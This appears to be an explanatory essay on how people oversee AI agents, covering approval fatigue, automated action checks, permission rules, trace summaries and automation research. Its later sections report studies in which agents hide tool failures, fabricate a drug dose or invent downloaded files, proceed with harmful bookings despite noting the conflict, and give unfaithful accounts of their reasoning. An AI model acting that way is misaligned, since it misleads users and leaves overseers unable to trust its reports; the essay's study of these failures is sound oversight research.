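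*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, we can't infer from them how often automatic approval goes well.

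### The experiment with planted commands

Better evidence of approval fatigue comes from an experiment in Anthropic's August article. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm.

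The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. In Anthropic's comparison, *auto mode*, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check had allowed. That means both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 percent with the check alone to 89.6 percent, so for commands like these, the testers' review added almost nothing to the automated check.

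There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic was testing its own product, in an article announcing that it would make auto mode the default, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer. The testers weren't working in their own codebases, so they had nothing of their own to lose. A developer who sees a command that would delete last month's work may well react differently. But developers at work might also review commands less carefully than the testers did, because they have deadlines and no researcher is paying for their time.

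Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the decline from 17 to 5 percent compares different people who saw the command at different points. Anthropic does not say whether it chose those points at random. The decline fits what Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said about their own habits, so I would be surprised if it were an artefact, but its exact size is much less certain.

Anthropic offers a second comparison, from real use. In May and June 2026 it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Nobody assigned users to a mode, however, and people may prefer manual approval for riskier work, which would produce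 such a gap even if the two modes were equally safe.

### A worked example

A reviewer's usefulness depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and 9,990 harmless. The table uses the rates from the experiment and the 0.4 percent false-block rate that Anthropic published for the automated check in March 2026.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped | Dangerous actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
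|---|---|---|---|
| Person approving every action | 1.4 of 10 | 8.6 of 10 | Not measured |
| Automated check | 8.9 of 10 | 1.1 of 10 | 40 of 9,990 |

The check blocks about 49 actions, of which only about 9 are dangerous. More than four in five blocks are false alarms, even though the check wrongly blocks only 4 in every 1,000 harmless actions. This happens because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1. If only one of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, about 98 percent of the blocks would be false alarms.

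A false alarm does little harm because the agent usually finds another way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

The experiment gives no false-refusal rate for people. In ordinary use they reject 3 percent of prompts, which would be 300 in this example, but many of these refusals would be sensible. For example, a user may refuse a harmless action because they want to do it themselves.

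The rates in the table come from different tests, so the example illustrates the arithmetic and isn't a forecast. The 89 percent is for clearly dangerous commands planted in the August experiment. The 0.4 percent comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports a test of an earlier version of the check on 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff. A version that catches more dangers may also block more harmless work. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised, the March version missed 17 percent. Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

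### What changes when the prompt says more

People did considerably better than 13.6 percent in two independent experiments. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or refuse 12 requests each. With an ordinary prompt, participants refused 45 percent of the unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Those who were asked to approve every action refused about 60 percent of the ones that went beyond the task.

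I don't think these results contradict Anthropic's. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, as were 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's, so participants saw bad requests often and soon had reason to look for them. Neither experiment lasted long enough to cause much fatigue. Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to real work.

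Hossain and colleagues also varied what the prompt showed, with 20 people for each version:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
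| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last version would show the user that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approving the request would send it to the auditor. The user would then decide whether that breaks the instructions. Every fact in the prompt is also in the log, so any difference between the two comes from how the facts are arranged.

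Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from stating the consequence was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95 percent credible interval ran from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7, so stating it may have made no difference. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and call it exploratory. With the best version, participants still approved about a quarter of unsafe requests and took twice as long over each decision as with the ordinary prompt.

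Approving 10,000 actions takes about 45 hours at 16.3 seconds each and about 92 hours at 33.2 seconds each. Prompts that people can judge properly are practical only if people see far fewer of them.

### Deciding in advance

In Anthropic's Plan Mode, the user reviews the agent's plan and can still intervene while the agent carries it out. Anthropic says it introduced the mode because people tune out repeated approval prompts when a task needs dozens of actions, and because users mostly want to judge the strategy.

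But a plan contains only what the agent foresaw. An employee who approved "file the hotel claim" has not approved splitting the bill in two after the system rejects the claim, so the agent has to stop again when the plan changes. Users seem to want such stops. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, since one early error can spoil all the later steps.

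Another approach is to have people set standing rules. Yan's experiment tested this with 113 participants, all supervising the same simulated day of 18 actions. Of these, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and 7 went beyond them, for example by posting publicly that the user was travelling or buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. In a third group, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest.

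The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9. But the group with rules blocked a smaller share of the actions that went beyond the task, by 20.1 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was running. They then mostly said yes when asked, and personally approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead in this group.

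When a prompt appeared for one of these actions, the group with rules approved it 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 40.3 percent in the group asked to approve every action. Part of the difference is due to selection, because "never" rules had already blocked 31 actions that the people who wrote the rules would presumably have refused. But even if those 31 had reached a prompt and been refused, the approval rate would have been 58 percent. Setting the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't establish whether it did.

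This result has two limitations. Yan recruited some participants later and put them all in the group with rules, so assignment was not fully random. Also, an action that goes beyond the task is not necessarily unwelcome. Most people in every group allowed the agent to phone the airport and confirm the flight, which nobody had asked it to do.

In the third group, the model asked about only 10 actions, including the 7 that went too far, so most of the prompts deserved attention. Participants still approved 46.1 percent of them. In this short session, cutting the routine prompts did not make people better at judging the remaining ones.

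Developers have also tried to make a single approval cover more actions. Salerno and colleagues note that two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI, distinguish a one-off approval from one that lasts for a session or longer. The risk is that a hurried click grants permanent permission. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" applies only within a specific boundary, such as a certain kind of resource, whereas the ordinary version gives the agent unrestricted use of the tool. Salerno and colleagues add that software should not treat repeated approval as a preference, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

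Refusals can be ambiguous too. Refusing to let an agent open a password file could mean "don't read this file" or "don't attempt anything that needs my password". Salerno and colleagues want prompts to let the user specify which they mean, because an agent that receives only the narrower refusal will often look for another way to achieve the same goal.

### What experienced users do

In the February 2026 study of Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

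Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. In its view, new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The interview study gives this some support, since 69.2 percent of the survey respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents. But 40.2 percent also said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and one interviewee described his method as crossing his fingers.

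The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Users who have switched off the prompts can only stop the agent halfway by interrupting it. People who found Claude Code frustrating probably gave up long before their 750th session, leaving a group that differs from new users in more than experience. Most importantly, the interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors people missed, so an experienced user who interrupts 9 percent of turns may be monitoring well or may be overlooking most of the errors that matter.

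At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user turned this off. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions for individual subscribers and teams, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. For new users who don't change the settings, an automated check now supervises sessions from the first one. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode, Auto-review, in which software also handles some approvals.

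### When the agent asks

On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. People interrupted only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones. If the questions are good, they are valuable because the agent asks most often on tasks where the user is least able to follow every step.

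Developers train for this behaviour. Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing when it would otherwise have to make an assumption. In Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company also favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on an assumption. In the 2024 first version of its counterpart, the Model Spec, OpenAI told models to ask a live user for clarification rather than guess when a request was materially unclear.

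Neither company wants an agent that asks about everything. Stopping at every uncertainty gives up most of the autonomy that made the agent useful, but an agent that never stops will sometimes do the wrong thing. Anthropic wants the agent to ask only when it couldn't find the answer itself. For example, the agent can look up the nightly hotel cap in the expenses policy, but only the employee knows which project the Tuesday dinner belongs to.

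Some questions of preference are still too small to ask. As a simple rule, the agent should ask when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that its guess is wrong, *L* is the loss from a wrong guess and *c* is the loss from the interruption. Say that refiling the dinner under another project would take 30 minutes and answering a question takes one minute. At a 20 percent chance of error, guessing would waste 6 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. At 2 percent, it would waste 36 seconds on average, so the agent should go ahead. When the loss is very large, as with a payment that nobody can recover, even a small chance of error justifies a question.

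The rule is hard to follow because it needs a good estimate of *p*, and Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence often distinguishes poorly between their successes and failures. The value of *c* also rises if each question makes the user less attentive to the next one. Anthropic says that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and its data include the number of questions but no measure of their quality.

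A model can also recognise a problem and carry on anyway. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate websites for users, in tasks where completing a booking or similar action would harm someone. One task involved an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker. When asked directly, models that reasoned before answering said to stop in 90 to 97 percent of the harmful tasks, compared with 9 to 15 percent of matching harmless ones. But agents carrying out the tasks often confirmed the harmful action. In 81 to 87 percent of one DeepSeek model's harmful runs, the agent had already written down the conflict. Good answers about risk therefore don't show that a model will pause at the right time, and an agent's own questions are a poor substitute for an outside check on actions that could hurt someone.

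### Fewer decisions or more friction

Anthropic argues that people should make fewer and larger decisions. It says effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. The decline over a session supports this, as do the 45 hours needed for 10,000 approvals. The company has a commercial reason to hold this view, and reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more code changes for review, but the independent surveys of developers also support the argument.

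The counterargument is that a few seconds of delay matter very little compared with an irreversible mistake. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the most informative prompt took twice as long as the ordinary one but was associated with less than half as many unsafe approvals. Larger decisions also have problems. A plan can't include what the agent hasn't yet thought of, and Yan's participants mostly used their standing rules to postpone the decision. People who have approved a plan may also be more likely to approve the steps that follow without checking them, a form of automation bias.

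Supporters of fewer decisions can reply that friction works only while it is rare. Hossain and colleagues' participants made 12 decisions each, and nobody has shown that they would read the two-hundredth consequence statement as carefully as the second. Bo and colleagues expected people to start ignoring even a one-line disclaimer.

The two positions are compatible if developers reserve friction for actions that are hard to undo. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts say whether and how the user can reverse an action, with stronger warnings or an additional confirmation for irreversible ones. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar design that sorts actions by reversibility and by how much damage a mistake would do, then blocks some outright, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. Anthropic still recommends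 that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

This could make the workload manageable. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls from customers' agents, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, the 10,000 actions in the earlier example would produce 80 prompts, which would take about 44 minutes to review at 33 seconds each. That is still more than the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing. But the testers saw their prompts in a single session, while a user's agent might take several days to perform 10,000 actions.

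Sorting actions this way is also hard. If the categories are too coarse, the agent stops for safe actions and the fatigue returns, and if they are too fine, somebody has to keep a long list of exceptions up to date. Reversibility can be misleading as well. A user can restore a deleted file from a backup but cannot undo an agent's reading of private messages, even though reading them changes no data. In Yan's experiment, 35 percent of the people who approved each action individually let the agent read private messages.

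## Traces, summaries and reports: following what an agent did

Unless people watch an agent as it works, they can learn about the actions they didn't approve only from the record it leaves, called a trace. For an agent that browses the web, the trace typically includes the planned steps, a line about each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, links to sources and screenshots. The model writes some of this, such as the reasons and summaries, and the surrounding software records the rest, such as the tool calls and their results.

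A complete trace is hard to use. It can run to thousands of words for a simple question, and Passi and Singh found that the information is scattered across plans, action records, tool calls and memory. Even a patient reader often can't work out why the agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint. Passi and Singh think developers tend to show what the system can easily output, such as a scrolling log, instead of what a person needs to notice.

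Products therefore shorten the trace, and each shortened version loses information. When the expenses agent splits a rejected hotel bill in two, the full trace contains the rejection and both later submissions. A summary of that step might read "Submitted the hotel bill in two parts", which leaves out the rejection. The final report lists two accepted claims, leaving out both the rejection and the fact that the claims came from one bill. The finance department would notice the problem only if it read the full trace. Even the full trace omits some things, such as a rule the agent never looked up.

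### Planning and acting jointly with an agent

Some interfaces are designed to keep the user involved throughout, so that less depends on the final report. Magentic-UI is a research system whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. The user can edit the plan before the agent starts, take over the live browser at any point, and approve or refuse irreversible actions. At the end, the user gets an answer with a summary of how the agent reached it. In Cocoa, another research system, the user and agent also plan and carry out tasks together.

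*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people and agents working together performed better than agents working alone. But a user has to notice a problem before correcting it. Users of Cocoa, one such collaborative system, spent more time inspecting output than on any other kind of interaction. The paper also cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

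They then ran three user studies of their own with Magentic-UI, which several of them had helped to build. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could use all of the system's controls:

- Adding a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to an online cart. The result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts.
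- Finding all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website and saving them to a file. The result was wrong in 5 of 10.
- Working out how much a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes if they visited four times a year. The result was wrong in 10 of 12.

Sixteen of 31 attempts ended with a wrong result, even though participants could edit the plan and watch the browser live. The most common error on the aquarium task was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed that, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

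Some participants saw a warning sign but carried on. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway. Others changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw the results, so even a carefully edited plan would not have covered everything. Participants asked to see more clearly what had changed when the agent revised its plan. They also wanted to go back to the step where an error occurred, fix it and continue from there.

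### Three ways to shorten a trace

The second study tested whether a better summary would help. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first. They looked at finished tasks and decided whether the agent's answer was correct, using one of three displays:

- A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A *citation* display explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots.
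- A *specification* listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick for each requirement the agent had met. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

The researchers made all the summaries by hand, and the full trace was always available. "Insufficient information" counted as a correct judgement on some tasks.

| Display | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements when the answer was right | Average time per task |
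|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display also came with different tasks, so the ranking could reflect easier tasks as much as better displays.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it keeps the overall approach, which is usually sensible, and drops the details of execution, where many errors occur. But participants also struggled with the specification, which gave no account of the process. They went back to the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and two for the citation display.

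### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the trace. Readers could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted.

Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer, could use the web freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts in the table follow from the percentages and averages the paper reports.

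| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught errors about 41 seconds faster with the new display, but they didn't catch more of them. Overall accuracy rose slightly (g = 0.18), entirely because people rejected two fewer correct answers.

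The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than those who accepted a right one, and that doubt could have prompted a second look. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both cases. A company testing such a display might easily miss the problem, since its users would work faster, feel surer and say they liked the new features.

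With only 12 participants, these results are uncertain. The effect on the time taken to catch errors was g = −0.65, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no effect. The effect on confidence in missed errors was g = 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes zero. The study also can't rule out a useful improvement in accuracy. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays, and several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life.

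The ticks may explain part of the rise in confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent falsely claimed to have met still got a green tick. Participants could check the sources the agent cited, but they had no easy way to tell whether it had overlooked a better one.

### When the plan stands in for the work

A plan is also a kind of summary, written before the agent acts. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, and interviews with developers suggest that people then rely heavily on the plans they accept. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, and 16 used agents at work at least several times a week.

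These developers put a lot of effort into planning. They drafted plans with the agent, broke large jobs into parts they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code themselves. They found it hard to know how much to spell out. One gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent may write a program that always stops at T, although the developer wanted a setting for the length of the stop.

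Several developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done and checked the plan instead of the code. One said of the agent's work between plan and result, "I don't care what it does in between." But an agent can depart from its plan. Another developer noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent starts doing things the developer never asked for.

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe three other shortcuts. Developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier shipped a feature in it after reviewing lines that "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

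Tests are the most defensible of these shortcuts because they run the code instead of relying on the agent's description of it. But they are only as good as the cases they cover, and the agent may have written them. Agreement between two agents is weaker evidence, since similar models can make the same mistake.

Few of the developers watched their agents work. They mostly assigned small tasks that finished quickly, and one found that redirecting an agent halfway worked so badly that it was better to stop it and start again. Correcting finished work was also laborious. An agent asked to fix one fault might change other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to review everything again.

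Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more material than anyone can read. This seems fair, particularly because developers took more care when the stakes were higher. They let agents run freely on prototypes, while one developer working on a larger shared system read and approved every line. But the study relied on developers' accounts of their own habits and did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through.

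### A check based on how flies walk

Passi and Singh observed a better shortcut in the computational biology laboratory. The agent's task was to label a fruit fly's leg movements as *stance*, when the leg is on the ground, or *swing*, when it is in the air. The analysis had five steps:

1. Tracking software finds fixed points on the fly's body in each video frame, including the tips of the legs, and records their positions in a table.
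2. The agent converts the positions into velocities.
3. It smooths the velocities, because the raw signal is so jagged that the labels would flicker between stance and swing.
4. It applies a cutoff. Below 20 on the graph, the leg counts as standing, and above 20 as swinging.
5. It uses a second file to find the periods when the fly was walking and keeps only the labels from those periods. A grooming fly also moves its legs, but there the labels would mean something else.

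The lead researcher first plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. In a walking fly the legs alternate, so one curve should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. A second graph showed the velocity, the cutoff and the walking periods. The researcher accepted that a trained classifier could also be a valid way to label the movements, but the cutoff had the advantage of being visible on the graph.

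This check works because it compares the agent's result with something the researcher knows about flies, so it doesn't rely on the agent's account of its method. It can miss an error at the fifth step, where the agent has to line up two files. Python and MATLAB can cause a one-frame shift there, and both graphs would still look right, so the alignment needs a separate check.

### Three months of reviewing conversations

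*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month action research study, in which researchers change the situation they are studying and observe what happens. The study followed eight university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant. Unlike the biologist, who knew what a correct result should look like, the tutors had no shared standard for judging the results.

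The assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. A researcher attended the tutors' twelve weekly meetings. The team also ran workshops after six and twelve weeks and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

In the first workshop, the tutors called the work repetitive and said they couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. In week nine, the researchers introduced six changes:

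- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a way to save a conversation for later
- an inbox with comments on the tutors' feedback
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- a way to send messages to students
- a single revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback so far

Tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. Questionnaire ratings of mastery (understanding the task and doing it well) rose for seven of the eight. But the tutors remained unsure whether their feedback mattered. The lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it change what students saw, so the assistant's instructions changed only once, and there was little effect for any interface to show.

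The tutors also contradicted one another. One realised they had seen a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that someone responsible for the assistant has to decide how it should behave. An interface can display that decision and help people discuss it, but can't make it for them. User studies of error detection face the same problem, since what counts as an error sometimes depends on who is judging. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought that was good enough.

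Tutors suggested grouping similar conversations so they could give feedback once per group. Faas and colleagues add that software could summarise each group, although the reviewer would then depend on accurate summaries. The study had only eight participants, who used the new features for about three weeks near the end of term. It examined how the work felt and did not measure whether the tutors found more faults.

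### When an agent's account of its work is wrong

Much of what these displays show comes from text the model wrote. The model's stated reasoning may not reveal what drove an action, because nothing guarantees that the action depends on it. A model can choose an answer for one reason and write down another. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect, and call them a poor substitute for a reliable audit. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10 percent of the time, while sounding very confident. Readable reasoning can help people spot problems, but even with the newest models they cannot depend on it to be complete or to show the real cause of an action.

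The final report can also hide a failure. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested how often this happens when something ordinary goes wrong, such as a file that won't open. They use the term *agentic upward deception*, by analogy with employees who hide bad news from their superiors. Their definition is

Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*)

where *g* is the user's goal, *R* is the final report and *τ* is the full record of what happened. Φ is 1 if the goal appears to have been achieved and 0 if not. The inequality therefore holds only when the report indicates success and the record shows failure. The definition does not require any intention to deceive.

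The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, each with something deliberately broken or removed. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's answer disclosed the problem.

| What went wrong | What counted as concealment | Average of 11 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | Answering without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
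| The file lacked the necessary information | Answering without mentioning this | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| The agent had no download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to download did not exist | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

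One agent had to find a patient's dose of the blood thinner Xarelto. Its log recorded "Dose found: None", but the agent gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Some agents invented whole documents and saved them under the name of the file they were supposed to download. This happened in 22.3 percent of tasks without a download tool and 45 percent of tasks where the file did not exist. Guo and colleagues did not count a file as fabricated if the file or the agent's answer contained any hint that it was made up. GPT-5 also often created such files, but consistently labelled them as synthetic.

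Guo and colleagues suggest that agents leave failures unreported because training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and because a tool failure often appears as one line of text that the agent can treat as a minor setback. In tests with three of the models, many tasks also required a fixed format, such as multiple choice. Removing that requirement reduced unreported failures from between 87.5 and 95 percent to between 47.5 and 72.5 percent. An expenses form that requires an amount and has no space for "receipt unreadable" may create the same pressure to give an answer without reporting the failure.

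Explicitly instructing the same three models not to guess and to report problems also helped, reducing the rate of concealment from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent. That is a large improvement from a simple change, but too many failures are still hidden for anyone to rely on the report alone.

These percentages do not measure how often agents mislead people in normal use, because the researchers set up every task to go wrong. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. GPT-5 reported every failed download when the file did not exist, and Guo and colleagues think this reflects OpenAI's training against deception. But it failed to mention the broken file reader in 62.5 percent of cases, so progress on one kind of failure may not carry over to another.

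### Checking the report against the log

Reviewers can check an agent's report against evidence that the model did not write. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call an agent's work verifiable when people can check its success, its compliance with rules and its important side effects using "evidence outside the model's own narrative". If the harness records each tool call and its result, the agent cannot change that record by writing a more favourable summary.

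A person, a program or a second model can then check the report against the log in two ways. The first is to look for the tool call that supports each statement in the report. If the report says that the agent filed the hotel claim, the log should contain a submission, the amount and the system's acceptance. The second is to go through the log and check that the report mentions every failure and important change. This would catch the rejected hotel claim, which the first check would miss because everything in the report is true. In the download tasks, the log would show no successful download, only a file that the agent had written itself.

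An agent's log can still be wrong about what the agent did. In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant read that the agent had added three items to the pizza order, but the browser showed only two. The checker should therefore look at the cart itself when the result matters. Zhu and Cai likewise recommend comparing the observed state of the environment with the user's goal instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. They add that a narrow coding agent, with tests and a record of every code change, may be easier to verify than a stronger model clicking through someone's account.

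Checking the log also won't detect a bad method that the agent reports accurately. If the biology agent had written that it used one fly to represent the group, its report would have matched the log, and a reader would still have needed to know why that was wrong. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, which would make such a check easier. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display did something similar, but its ticks repeated the agent's claims. A useful next experiment would base the ticks on tool results and test whether people then catch more than 13 of 24 wrong answers.

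## The overseer's attention and skill, and how many agents one person can supervise

Prompts, summaries and logs help only if the overseer is paying attention and knows the work well enough to recognise a mistake. Research on automation suggests that supervising a machine weakens both attention and skill.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. It begins with a designer who considers human operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. They also have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation makes people worse at both.

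Taking over from automation requires skill. A practised operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a novice. Knowledge fades too, because people can quickly recall only what they use often. They also build that knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, which they can't do while only watching. Bainbridge noted that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. Operators also have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary operation.

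Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.

When a company installs a computer because it makes decisions better or faster than a person, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it's unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the computer. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring an impossible task. She concluded that automation leaves people with a job that only someone already controlling the process could do, and that the most reliable systems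 may need the most operator training because their operators get the least practice.

Some of this applies to agents better than the rest. Filing expenses takes no manual skill, and a user can usually pause an agent, whereas a pilot can't pause an aircraft. But an employee who hasn't filed a claim by hand for a year may well have forgotten that splitting a bill to get under the cap is against the rules. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is out of control. An agent that works around every obstacle hides problems in much the same way, and her advice that automatic systems should make their failures obvious seems at least as relevant now.

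### Situation awareness

*Situation awareness* is a person's perception and understanding of what is happening in the system they are responsible for. It differs from skill, which is general knowledge of how such work is done. An expert accountant has the skill to check an expense claim but lacks situation awareness if they don't know which claims the agent has already submitted.

Bainbridge wrote that operators keep in mind the results of their own predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. She called this the operator's working storage and noted that it takes time to build up. Operators running a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

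Someone who only watches a system makes few predictions or decisions, and so has little understanding of the situation to draw on when they need to step in. Human factors researchers call the result the out-of-the-loop performance problem. An employee who files expense claims by hand knows that the system rejected the hotel bill, because they had to deal with the rejection. If an agent files the claim and comes back after 40 minutes with a one-line question, the employee has to reconstruct what happened before they can answer it well.

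### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

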